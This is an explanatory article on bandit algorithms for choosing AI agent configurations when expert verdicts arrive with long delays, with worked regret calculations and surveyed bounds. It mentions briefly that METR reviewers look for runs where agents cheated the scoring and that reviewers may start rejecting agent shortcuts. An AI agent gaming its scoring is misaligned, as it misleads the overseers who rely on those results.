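# Delayed feedback in bandit models of expert review

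## Expert review as a bandit problem

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among K options, called arms, without knowing in advance how good each one is. In each round it picks one arm and observes an outcome that depends partly on the arm and partly on chance. It stops after T rounds, a number called the horizon. The problem's name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, but the subject began in medicine. In 1933 the statistician William R. Thompson asked how doctors might shift patients toward the better of two treatments while the evidence was still coming in. Web companies now use the same mathematics to decide which advertisement to show.

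Expert review of AI agents has the same structure. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The operator chooses a configuration, which consists of the model, its instructions and its tools. Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent did, which an expert reads and judges. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models customer service in this way. Its arms are whole service configurations, including routing rules, prompts and the underlying model, and it treats the expert's audit of the text as the true outcome.

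Some agent work doesn't need expert review, since tests can check code. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of AI measurements from the nonprofit METR, reports that agents do substantially worse when graders score their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a starker case in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful, a judgment that no test script could have made.

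In the standard bandit problem, the learner observes the outcome of each choice before making the next. Because experts are slow, a learner that depends on them may make hundreds of further choices before it receives feedback on the first.

### A running example

In this invented example, a company is choosing among four configurations of an agent, arms 1 to 4. In the long run, experts would accept 70 percent of the trajectories from arm 1, 60 percent from arm 2, 50 percent from arm 3 and 40 percent from arm 4, but the company does not know these rates. It starts 20 trajectories each working day and stops after T = 2,000, which takes 100 working days, or about five months.

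Every verdict returns after ten working days. Bandit theory measures delay in rounds, and 20 rounds pass each day, so the delay is d = 200. After the first ten days, about 200 verdicts are outstanding at any moment, so the peak number outstanding, σmax, is also about 200. The total delay D, summed over all 2,000 rounds, is 400,000. Verdicts on trajectories from the last ten days arrive after the final choice, so they cannot affect any choice. Because delay is measured in rounds, d would double to 400 if the company started 40 trajectories a day and reviewers still took ten days.

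Acceptance rates in this range are plausible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's own coding agents had a success rate of 46 percent in October 2026 on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These are estimates of success rather than expert verdicts, but they fall in the same middle range, where neither success nor failure can be assumed.

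### Regret, exploring and exploiting

If the company always chose arm 1, it could expect 1,400 accepted trajectories. Regret is the total outcome lost compared with that. Each of the other arms has a gap Δ, the difference between the best arm's mean outcome and its own: 0.1 for arm 2, 0.2 for arm 3 and 0.3 for arm 4. Expected regret depends only on how often the learner picks each of them:

regret = 0.1 × N₂ + 0.2 × N₃ + 0.3 × N₄

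where N₂, N₃ and N₄ are the expected numbers of times that the learner picks arms 2, 3 and 4. Splitting the 2,000 rounds evenly costs 300 accepted trajectories. Staying with arm 4 throughout costs 600.

The learner can find the best arm only by using some rounds on the others. Suppose the company tries each arm ten times, waits for the verdicts and commits to the leader. Nearly one time in four, arm 2 will have more acceptances than arm 1 by luck, and committing to arm 2 for the remaining 1,960 rounds loses 196 acceptances. Trying each arm 400 times makes this mistake very unlikely, but the trial then loses 240 acceptances. Choosing an arm to learn about it is called exploration, and choosing the arm that looks best so far is called exploitation. A good algorithm moves from exploration to exploitation as evidence accumulates, rather than switching at a fixed round. Bandit researchers have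 three standard ways of doing this, which are easiest to follow when verdicts arrive immediately.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms rank arms by an optimistic estimate, which is the arm's average outcome plus a bonus that shrinks as its verdicts accumulate. In the classical version, UCB1, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of verdicts on that arm, and the learner plays the arm with the highest score. Suppose that at round 400 one arm has 112 acceptances out of 160 and another has 25 out of 50. Their averages are 0.70 and 0.50 and their bonuses are 0.27 and 0.49, so their scores are 0.97 and 0.99. UCB1 picks the arm with the worse record because it has fewer verdicts. If that arm really is bad, further verdicts pull its score down. Over a long horizon T, the learner picks an arm with gap Δ a number of times proportional to at most (ln T)/Δ²,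 and each pick adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes regret of order (ln T)/Δ. Arms with small gaps can therefore add more regret than clearly bad ones, because the learner needs many more picks to distinguish them from the best arm, even though each pick adds little.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, replaces the bonus with randomness. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown acceptance rate. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the usual choice is a beta distribution, which starts flat and becomes Beta(1 + acceptances, 1 + rejections). In each round, the learner draws one value from every arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. If arm 1 has 14 acceptances out of 20 and arm 2 has 12 out of 20, arm 2 gets the higher draw about 26 percent of the time. With 140 and 120 acceptances out of 200, that falls to about 2 percent. The learner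 therefore plays each arm roughly in proportion to the probability that it is the best, without needing a set schedule for exploration.

In successive elimination, the learner plays every remaining arm equally often and puts a confidence interval around each average. When the top of one arm's interval falls below the bottom of another's, the learner permanently drops the lower arm. A simple interval has half-width √(ln(2KT/p) / (2n)), where n is the number of verdicts on each arm and p is the largest probability the company will accept that any interval ever misses the true rate. With p = 0.05, the half-width in the example is √(6.34/n). Two intervals separate once the averages differ by more than two half-widths. If the averages equal the true rates, the learner drops arm 4 after about 280 verdicts per arm, or some 1,130 rounds. Dropping arm 3 would take about 630 verdicts per arm, which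 the learner does not reach before the horizon. Tighter intervals would speed this up, but 2,000 expert verdicts is still limited evidence for separating arms that are 0.1 apart.

### Choosing arms and buying labels

In active learning, the learner starts with a pool of unlabeled cases and chooses which ones an expert should label, in order to train a model that predicts the labels. Each label takes expert time. In agent review, the cases are finished trajectories and the labels are verdicts, so the learner must decide which trajectories are worth reviewing. A bandit algorithm is designed to achieve good outcomes while it learns, whereas an active learner gets no reward for an acceptance and selects the trajectories whose verdicts would most improve its predictions.

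The two aims can favor different arms. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule in active learning, requests the label that the current model predicts with the least certainty. In the example, it would tend to choose trajectories from arm 3, where either verdict is equally likely, while a bandit learner would try to avoid that arm. A known weakness of the rule is that another label helps if a verdict is hard to predict because the model was trained on too few similar cases, but not if it is hard to predict because experts are evenly split on such work.

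Best-arm identification lies between these two. The learner must identify the best arm with a chosen level of confidence and at the lowest cost, regardless of how many poor outcomes it sees along the way. In the version studied by Ao and colleagues, the learner chooses which configuration to evaluate, always receives a cheap score from a language model, and then decides whether to pay for a human audit as well. Their illustrative prices are $0.01 for the automated score and $0.20 for the audit. An hour of a specialist's time costs far more than that, which strengthens the case for choosing audits carefully.

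### Three parts of a verdict's delay

Each of these methods learns only when a verdict arrives, so in the first ten days of the example they have no verdicts to learn from. A verdict's delay is the sum of the agent's running time, the finished trajectory's wait in the review queue and the expert's reading time. The published evidence on these three is very uneven.

The best-known figures on task length measure how long tasks take people, not how long agents run. METR times skilled people on a suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. By May 2026 METR was warning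 that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence that November, and according to Newsroom America the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a secondhand figure, from The Information, of about one human working week for recent models.

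The time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. The time horizons also do not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague instructions and broken tools.

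METR says that, as a rough ratio, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It gives no exact times because they vary too much with the provider and the setup. If an agent needed a fifth of the human time, a forty-hour task would take it eight hours, though a ratio observed on shorter tasks may not hold for week-long ones. OpenAI has published total running times. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the running time of agents per OpenAI researcher grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays each day. The later figure is about 46 hours a day, which is possible only because the agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least 16. When people work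 this way, they start new trajectories before the old ones finish, so they would still have to choose some trajectories before getting verdicts on earlier ones, even if every reviewer answered immediately.

Nobody appears to publish a figure for the wait in the queue. The closest available is METR's description of its own evaluations, in which about 1,000 agent runs should in theory take around a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR's staff restart failed runs, repair tasks and look for cases in which the agent cheated the scoring, and then several human reviewers check the runs that looked suspicious. The one to two weeks therefore include repair and reading as well as waiting, but computation accounts for little of that time. Ao and colleagues point to the underlying imbalance, noting that a call-center supervisor may manage to review a few dozen calls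 a day out of thousands, and that human experts, unlike an automated judge, are not continuously on standby.

Review teams could easily keep better records. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, logs an expert's active working time separately from the time the expert spends waiting for the AI to generate. In review, the file waits for the expert, so a team would need to log that wait separately from the expert's reading time.

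The firmest figure is for reading time. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, which they ranked with written reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. That time covers more than one finished piece of work, but not the long record of steps that an expert reviewing an agent may also have to read. The graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. A bandit model that treats the verdict as the outcome that matters is therefore a simplification, since a second expert would quite often have reached a different verdict.

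By these figures, if the agent finishes within a day and the expert reads for an hour or two, the file in the example spends more than eight of the ten working days in the queue. Even at one hour each, reading 20 trajectories a day takes two and a half full-time reviewers. Adding a reviewer might shorten the delay, but faster agents would barely change it.

### Six models of delay

How a learner can handle late verdicts depends on why they are late. Theorists work with several assumptions about the delay, which differ in how far they treat a verdict's timing as independent of everything else.

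| Delay model | What determines the delay | Example in expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing varies; d is the same for every verdict | Reviewers return each file after ten working days |
| Random | Chance, with the same distribution for every arm and outcome | Some files happen to reach a busy reviewer |
| Arbitrary | Anything; the theory assumes no pattern | Holidays, a reorganization, a resignation |
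| Arm-dependent | The configuration that produced the trajectory | One configuration leaves records three times as long |
| Outcome-dependent | The verdict itself | Reviewers accept quickly but take days to document a rejection |
| Caused by the learner | What the learner has already submitted | The learner sends 40 files a day to a team that can read 20 |

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, give a general protocol for learning from delayed feedback. In each round the learner makes a choice, but feedback on the outcome arrives some number of rounds later. Each piece of feedback carries a timestamp that identifies the choice it belongs to, because verdicts can arrive out of order. An expert's verdict on Thursday's trajectory may come back before the verdict on Tuesday's. Their motivating case is web advertising, where a site must keep placing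 ads while it waits to learn whether earlier visitors clicked. They credit the first analysis to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), who assumed a fixed delay that the learner knows in advance. Joulani and colleagues extend the theory to random delays and, where outcomes come from a fixed distribution, to delays whose distribution depends on the arm. They find that delay adds to regret when outcomes come from a fixed distribution and multiplies it when an adversary may choose them.

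The analysis by Joulani and colleagues depends on the number of outstanding verdicts rather than the delay of any single one. With a fixed delay, the peak number outstanding equals the delay, which is 200 in the example. If each delay is instead an independent random draw with a mean of m rounds, they show that the expected peak over n rounds is at most m + 2 ln n + √(4m ln n) + 1, or about 294 in the example, where m is 200. Irregular reviewers would therefore raise the company's expected peak by at most about half, even if some individual files took very long.

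Arm-dependent delay is mostly an inconvenience, because evidence on the slow arm arrives late but is still representative. Outcome-dependent delay is more harmful. Suppose that acceptances took five working days and rejections fifteen. For ten days after the first verdicts arrived, the company would see only acceptances from all four arms, and a learner that averaged the verdicts received so far would estimate arm 4's acceptance rate at 100%. The problem changes again when the learner itself causes the delay, because each submission then affects how long later ones wait. The delay in the example stays fixed at ten days only as long as the reviewers finish 20 trajectories a day. If the company sent 40 a day to the same team, the backlog would grow by 20 files daily, and after two working weeks a new file would wait ten days longer than it does now.

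## The cost of delay when outcomes are stable

Suppose each configuration's acceptance rate stays the same throughout the project, and the time a verdict takes does not depend on whether it is an acceptance or a rejection. A verdict that arrives after ten days is then as informative as one that arrives at once. The learner still loses something by choosing before it arrives, but that loss depends on how many verdicts are outstanding and hardly at all on the project's length. Joulani and colleagues proved this by showing how to convert any bandit algorithm built for immediate feedback into one that works with delayed feedback.

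### Storing verdicts in queues

Their method, Queued Partial Monitoring with Delays (QPM-D), runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, the base algorithm, inside an outer program. The outer program keeps a separate queue of unused verdicts for each arm and works as follows:

1. The base algorithm names the next arm to play.
2. If that arm's queue contains a verdict, the outer program passes it to the base algorithm, which updates its estimates and names an arm again. This uses up no real round, and the program repeats it for as long as the named arm has a stored verdict.
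3. If the queue is empty, the company starts a real trajectory with the named arm.
4. Verdicts that come back from the reviewers join the queues of their arms, and the program returns to step 2.

If no verdict on the arm selected by the base algorithm has come back by the next round, the company plays that arm again. Suppose the base algorithm is UCB1, which begins by trying every arm once. It selects arm 1, and the company runs that arm for ten working days until the first verdict comes back. The algorithm then selects arm 2, which the company runs for the next ten days, and arms 3 and 4 follow in the same way. After 40 working days, the company has started about 200 trajectories with each arm, and the queues for arms 1 to 3 each hold almost 200 unused verdicts. The base algorithm can then use these verdicts to make hundreds of decisions almost instantly.

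The base algorithm always receives a verdict on the arm it has chosen before it chooses another, so it runs exactly as it would without delay. The verdict usually belongs to an earlier trajectory, but this makes no difference because all verdicts on one arm are independent draws from the same distribution. Substituting an earlier verdict would fail if outcomes could change arbitrarily over time.

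The rest of the proof is counting. Consider the last round in which the company plays arm 4. The queue for arm 4 must be empty, or the program would have used a stored verdict instead. The base algorithm has therefore already used every verdict on arm 4 that has come back, and the only trajectories it has not taken into account are the outstanding ones. So the company's picks of arm 4 exceed the base algorithm's picks by at most G₄, the largest number of arm 4 verdicts outstanding at any one time. The same holds for every arm. Multiplying each arm's extra picks by its gap and adding them up gives

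regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Δ₁E[G₁] + Δ₂E[G₂] + … + Δ_K E[G_K]

where E[Gᵢ] is the expected value of that largest number for arm i.

QPM-D stores every unused verdict, which takes a lot of memory when delays are long. Joulani and colleagues also give a simpler method, Delayed-UCB1, which applies the UCB1 formula to whatever verdicts have arrived. Delay adds the same amount of regret as it does with QPM-D, for a similar reason. UCB1 needs a certain number of verdicts on a bad arm before that arm's score falls below the best arm's. While waiting for them, the learner may pick the bad arm again, but never more times than there are verdicts on it still outstanding.

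### What delay adds in the example

With a fixed delay of 200 rounds, no arm can have more than 200 verdicts outstanding. The table compares the term that the delay adds to the regret with (ln T)/Δ, the leading part of the delay-free regret without its constants.

| Arm | Gap Δ | Cost of learning, (ln T)/Δ | Added by delay, at most Δ × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 76 | 20 |
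| 3 | 0.2 | 38 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 0.6 | 139 | 120 |

The loss from learning is large for arm 2, which is hard to tell apart from arm 1, while the loss from delay is large for arm 4, where each uninformed choice loses more. With 20,000 rounds instead of 2,000, the total loss from learning rises to about 182, while the total loss from delay stays at 120. If reviewers took twice as long, the delay total would double to 240 and the learning total would not change. Random delays with the same mean raise the expected peak of outstanding verdicts to at most about 294, as calculated earlier, and the delay total to at most about 176.

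The constants matter in a project this short. The theorem for Delayed-UCB1 multiplies the logarithmic terms by 8 and adds 3.5Δ for each arm, so it guarantees only that learning loses no more than about 1,117 acceptances. Even if the company used arm 4 for the whole project, it would lose no more than 600. The guarantee is therefore too loose to serve as a forecast here, though bounds like these show how regret changes with the delay, the gaps and the horizon. Setting the arms' UCB1 scores equal at the last round gives a rough estimate that UCB1 with immediate verdicts would pick arm 2 about 360 times, arm 3 about 160 times and arm 4 about 90 times, for a loss of about 97 acceptances.

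The delay total of 120 also looks too high by a simpler calculation. The company has no verdicts for the first ten working days. If it divides those 200 rounds evenly among the four arms, it loses the average gap of 0.15 per round, or 30 acceptances in total. No algorithm can be sure of losing less, since nothing distinguishes the best arm from the worst before the first verdict. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) turns this argument into a formal lower bound for gaps of up to 0.25. On at least one ordering of the arms, any algorithm with a reasonable general guarantee must lose at least half of the average gap times the delay, in addition to what it loses while learning which arm is best.

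The bound of 120 is four times the loss from the blind start because Gᵢ is a maximum over the whole project. The four arms share 200 outstanding verdicts at any one time, but each arm can reach 200 at a different time. This happens in the first 40 days of QPM-D above, when the company runs each arm for ten days in turn and loses 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120. UCB1 would have lost part of that 120 to exploration even without the delay, so the delay itself adds less than 120. If the learner always divided its choices evenly, each arm would have only about 50 verdicts outstanding, and the same formula would give 0.6 × 50 = 30.

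Later algorithms achieve this by keeping their choices balanced. Lancewicki and colleagues' bound for successive elimination has an added term proportional to the delay times the largest gap, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of K. Ignoring that factor, the term is 60 in the example. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) replaces the largest gap with the average gap, which gives 30. Its algorithm drops an arm only when the arm's record is worse by several confidence widths. This stricter test removes arms roughly in order of how bad they are, so the worst are gone by the time few arms remain to share the outstanding verdicts. The result holds for any pattern of delays, with σmax in place of the fixed delay. Both bounds omit constants that the figure of 120 includes, so 60 and 30 show only how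 the bounds scale.

### Repeating a choice or spreading choices

The difference between 120 and 30 comes from how an algorithm chooses while verdicts are pending. A UCB rule is deterministic, so it repeats its choice as long as the order of the scores stays the same. In the earlier illustration, UCB1 narrowly favored an arm with 25 acceptances out of 50 over one with a better record. With immediate verdicts, two rejections in a row would make it switch. With a delay of 200 rounds, those rejections arrive ten working days later. Unless verdicts from earlier rounds reverse the order of the scores, UCB1 stays with the weaker arm for all 200 rounds, which loses 40 acceptances if that arm is arm 3.

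Lancewicki and colleagues showed that this can happen with one arm after another. For any fixed delay d of at least K rounds, they constructed a problem on which UCB loses an amount proportional to K × d, so a better proof for UCB could not remove the extra factor of K in the older bound. Successive elimination avoids the problem by playing all the remaining arms in turn. To collect m verdicts on each of K arms, it needs about Km + d rounds, whereas UCB may need K(m + d). For 50 verdicts on each of the company's four arms, successive elimination needs about 400 rounds and UCB may need as many as 1,000.

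Delay can add very little to the losses of successive elimination. If the observed averages equal the true rates, the version described earlier drops arm 4 after about 1,130 rounds when verdicts are immediate, and loses about 256 acceptances over the project. With the ten-day delay, it needs just as many verdicts but receives them 200 rounds later, so it drops arm 4 after about 1,330 rounds. During those extra 200 rounds, it divides its choices among four arms instead of three, which raises its average loss per round from 0.10 to 0.15. The delay therefore adds 10 lost acceptances, a small increase because successive elimination is slow to drop arms even without a delay.

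Thompson sampling spreads its choices across the arms by drawing at random from each arm's distribution. Before any verdict arrives, all four distributions are flat, so each arm gets about 50 of the first 200 trajectories. Later choices depend on the verdicts. In the earlier case of 14 acceptances against 12, arm 2 still gets about a quarter of the rounds until new verdicts change the distributions. If both arms had the same number of verdicts, UCB1 would give all of those rounds to arm 1. That would be the right choice here, but if arm 2 were ahead by chance, UCB1 would make 200 wrong choices before any of their results arrived.

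Chapelle and Li reported in 2011 that Thompson sampling is robust to delay in practice. Wu and Wager (2022), in *Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays*, tested this more systematically. They made no adjustment for delay, updating each distribution whenever a verdict arrived, and compared the algorithm with Delayed-UCB1 and successive elimination. The main test had 20 arms, with success rates drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75, a fixed delay of 250 rounds and a horizon of 20,000 rounds. Averaged over 100 runs, Thompson sampling had significantly lower regret than both competitors, and its regret stopped growing long before theirs did. Wu and Wager plot the results as curves without giving totals. The methods did not differ significantly at zero delay, but the gap widened as the delay increased, which suggests that the advantage comes from how Thompson sampling behaves while feedback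 is pending.

Another of their tests is closer to the company's problem, with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, random delays averaging about 100 rounds and a horizon of 10,000. Over 200 runs, Thompson sampling did much better than the other methods, including a UCB algorithm given the exact distribution of the delays. But Thompson sampling's regret was large in some tests where the delay depended on the outcome.

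Lancewicki and colleagues compared UCB with successive elimination using 20 arms and the same range of success rates. UCB did better with no delay, but its regret rose steadily with the delay, and successive elimination overtook it at a delay of around 200 rounds. The company's delay is also 200, but this crossover point does not apply to four arms and a horizon of 2,000, because UCB's regret grows with the number of arms it has to wait for.

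### When some verdicts take very long

Bounds based on the number of outstanding verdicts become weak if a few verdicts are extremely late. Suppose that 90 percent of the company's files come back after ten working days and the other 10 percent take longer than the whole project. The late files accumulate, so about 380 verdicts are outstanding by the end of the 2,000 rounds. In a project of 20,000 rounds with the same share of late files, there would be about 2,180. The part of the bound due to delay, which was supposed to be fixed, therefore grows with the horizon. The mean delay is no better as a measure, since a few very late files can make it arbitrarily large.

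Yet the learner still receives nine verdicts out of ten on time, and as long as lateness is unrelated to the outcome, those nine are representative. Lancewicki and colleagues replaced the mean with a quantile. Let d(q) be the number of rounds within which a fraction q of verdicts arrive, so that d(0.5) is the median delay. If the delays have the same distribution for every arm, the regret of successive elimination is at most of order

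(1/q) × [(ln T)/Δ₂ + … + (ln T)/Δ_K] + d(q)

for whichever q gives the smallest total. The learner does not have to choose q or know anything about the delays, because q appears only in the analysis. A small q means a short wait but treats more of the verdicts as missing, so the learner needs 1/q times as many trajectories to collect the same evidence. In the example, q = 0.9 gives a wait of 200 rounds and raises the learning total from 139 to about 155. The slowest tenth of the files therefore costs about 15 acceptances before constants, whether they take five months or five years.

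They explain the idea with a thought experiment. If the learner knew in advance which verdicts would take longer than the median, it could run a standard algorithm on the fast half of the rounds, where no delay exceeds the median, and copy that algorithm's latest choice in the slow half. Because outcomes do not depend on the delay, the copied choices lose about as much as the originals, so the total regret is roughly double the regret from the fast rounds. Successive elimination gets a guarantee of this kind without knowing the delays in advance.

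The bound remains useful even when the mean delay is infinite. Pareto distributions are a standard model of heavy tails, where very large values are rare but not negligible. Their tails follow a power law with exponent α, and their mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. The median is 2^(1/α), which is only 32 rounds for α = 0.2. Lancewicki and colleagues report that an earlier bound for such delays, by Gael and others in 2020, contains the term (8/Δ)^((1−α)/α). For α = 0.2 and a gap Δ of 0.1, this term is 80 to the fourth power, or about 41 million rounds.

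Lancewicki and colleagues also reran the 2020 experiment, which had two arms, 3,000 rounds and Pareto delays with α = 1 for one arm and 0.2 for the other. Across 300 runs, successive elimination had lower regret than the earlier algorithm, PatientBandits, at every gap tested between 0.04 and 0.6. PatientBandits was given information about the tail, but it was built for a harder problem in which some feedback is ambiguous. Wu and Wager used a similar setup with success rates of 0.40 and 0.45 and found that Delayed-UCB1 did much better than both, and Thompson sampling better still. Successive elimination has the strongest guarantees of these methods, but others often do better in simulations.

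Wu and Wager also proved a quantile bound for Thompson sampling, which they believe is the first for that algorithm with delays of unlimited length. It is looser than their bound for successive elimination. The loss from delay grows in proportion to the number of arms, and in the full theorem for two arms, part of the loss from learning grows with 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ, which makes a large difference when the arms have similar average rewards. Thompson sampling performed well in their tests with 20 arms, so the bound may be loose because of the proof rather than the algorithm, but they leave the question open.

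Delays can also differ between arms. If the best configuration produces long records that reviewers are slow to finish, successive elimination has to keep playing weaker arms while it waits for verdicts on the best one. Lancewicki and colleagues designed a phased version for this case. In each phase, it stops playing an arm once it has received enough verdicts on it, and keeps playing the others until they have enough too. If the best arm is the slow one, the extra rounds go to that arm and add no regret. The regret bound therefore does not depend on the best arm's delay, but the delay term for the other arms grows by a factor of ln T.

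### Arms described by features

So far, a verdict on one arm has provided no information about any other, which is wasteful when configurations share parts. Suppose the company widened its choice to every combination of four models, three sets of instructions and three sets of tools. That makes 36 arms, and a UCB rule that waited 200 rounds on each would need 7,200 rounds, more than three times the length of the project. But ten yes-or-no features, one for each component, can describe all 36 arms.

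A linear bandit models an arm's expected outcome as the sum of its features' unknown weights. The number of features is the dimension n, here 10. A verdict on one configuration improves the estimates for every other configuration that shares a component with it. The linear assumption is wrong if components interact, for instance if a set of instructions improves one model's results and worsens another's. A generalized linear bandit passes the sum through a fixed curve. With the logistic curve, predicted acceptance rates stay between 0 and 1.

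Shared weights make delay harder to analyze, because each missing verdict affects the estimates for many arms. The usual proofs rely on updating the estimates after every choice, but with delay some rounds bring no verdicts and others bring several. Zhou and others in 2019, and Blanchet and others in 2020, dealt with this by enlarging the exploration bonus according to the number of missing verdicts. Their algorithms required the mean delay m in advance, and their guarantees lost the additive form, with a delay penalty of order √(nTm) that keeps growing with the horizon.

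Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited*, recovered an additive penalty, of order n^(3/2) × m, with an algorithm that doesn't need to know the delays in advance. It fits the model to the verdicts received so far and chooses optimistically, as UCB does. In the proof, they divide the learner's uncertainty about each choice into the part that would remain if every verdict were in and an excess due to the missing ones. Summed over the whole project, the first part grows with √T, as it does without delay. The excess depends on the delays and on the square of the first part. Since the first part shrinks as evidence accumulates, its square shrinks faster, and the squares add up to only about n ln T, so the delay penalty hardly grows with the horizon.

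Howson and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with 5, 10 or 20 features, 100 randomly generated options in each round, a horizon of 100,000 rounds and mean delays of 100 to 1,000 rounds. Over 30 runs of each setting, their algorithm had lower regret than the one with enlarged bonuses. Pareto delays increased regret less than exponential or uniform delays with the same mean. They suggest that this is because at least 95 percent of the Pareto delays were no longer than 20 rounds. If so, the typical delay mattered more than the mean, as one would expect from the quantile bounds for separate arms. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) extends the problem beyond linear models, using delayed neural-network versions of UCB and Thompson sampling.

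The factor n^(3/2) remained unexplained, since nothing like it appears when arms are separate. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, removed it in June 2026 for linear bandits with a fixed list of arms. They proved that regret is at most of order

√(nT log(KT)) + the largest mean delay of any arm

The delay term no longer contains the dimension. Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm works in phases. In each phase it plays the remaining arms in proportions chosen to estimate all of them accurately, waits until it has enough verdicts, drops the arms that are clearly worse and then halves the margin of error it aims for. The most efficient proportions can include some arms only very rarely. This does no harm without delay, but with random delays a whole phase may have to wait for a few verdicts on one of those arms. Schlisselberg and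 colleagues showed that the algorithm can give every arm it uses a reasonable minimum share and lose only a constant factor in precision. They also proved a quantile version, in which the learning term is √(nT log(KT)/q) and the delay term is the longest d(q) of any arm.

For the company, n = 10, T = 2,000 and the mean delay is 200. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the delay penalty is 2,000 under the bound from 2019 and 2020, about 6,300 under Howson and colleagues' bound, and 200 under the 2026 bound. Howson and colleagues' penalty is the largest because their bound improves on the older one only in projects longer than n² × m, which is 20,000 rounds here. The first two figures are uninformative because the company cannot lose more than 2,000 acceptances in 2,000 rounds. The learning term in the 2026 bound is about 470, so by this measure the company would lose more from learning about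 the 36 configurations than from waiting for reviewers.

The earlier result is still useful because the 2026 result requires the acceptance rate itself to be linear in the features and the same arms to be available throughout. Howson and colleagues allow the logistic curve and a different set of arms in every round. A company needs the set to change if it wants to choose the configuration according to the task. They left open whether the delay penalty in this more flexible setting has to depend on the number of features.

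## The cost of delay when outcomes can change arbitrarily

Acceptance rates may not stay fixed for five months. The company might give its agents longer tasks, or stricter reviewers might replace the current ones. Reviewers can also change their standards, for instance by starting to reject a shortcut they used to overlook. Methods that assume stable outcomes can then fail badly. With the ten-day delay, successive elimination drops arm 4 after about 1,330 rounds and never tries it again, so it would not detect a later change in tasks that made arm 4 the best configuration.

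The adversarial model makes no assumption about acceptance rates. Before the project starts, an imaginary opponent sets every arm's outcome in every round, following any pattern or none. The opponent may know the learner's algorithm but not its random draws. Regret now means the number of acceptances lost compared with always picking the arm that has the most over the whole project. The opponent also fixes the delays in advance, so they can follow any pattern but cannot depend on the arm the learner picks. The model therefore covers delays caused by holidays and resignations, but not delays caused by reviewers taking longer over rejections.

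This model is too cautious for expert review. Its guarantees must hold even if verdicts change in the most damaging way and at the worst time, but reviewers have no reason to work against the algorithm. For example, a stricter reviewer may lower all four acceptance rates and leave their order unchanged. In another respect, the model's standard is too weak. It compares the learner with a single arm throughout, so a learner can have low regret without ever switching, even if arm 1 is best in the first half of the project and arm 4 in the second.

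### Running many learners in turn

QPM-D doesn't work here, because it uses old verdicts in place of new ones. For the adversarial case, Joulani and colleagues proposed Black-Box Online Learning under Delayed feedback (BOLD), which runs several copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. In each round, BOLD gives the choice to a copy that isn't waiting for a verdict, or creates a new copy if all are waiting. When a verdict arrives, only the copy that made the choice receives it. Each copy therefore gets the verdict on its last choice before choosing again, so the algorithm's guarantee for immediate feedback still applies to each copy.

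With a fixed delay, BOLD needs d + 1 copies, which take turns. Each makes T/(d + 1) choices. Without delay, the best possible guarantee for K arms over n rounds is of order √(Kn), so the copies together have regret of order

(d + 1) × √(K × T/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)KT)

Delay thus multiplies the regret by √(d + 1). In the example, this raises it from about 89 to about 1,268, ignoring constants. The company would be running 201 learners that make about ten choices each. Each learner would learn only from its own ten or so verdicts, and not from the other 1,990, and ten verdicts provide little information about four arms.

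Weinberger and Ordentlich, who introduced the version for fixed delays, had proved that no method can do better when the learner eventually sees the outcome of every arm in every round. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether this also held when the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it picked.

### Learning from every late verdict

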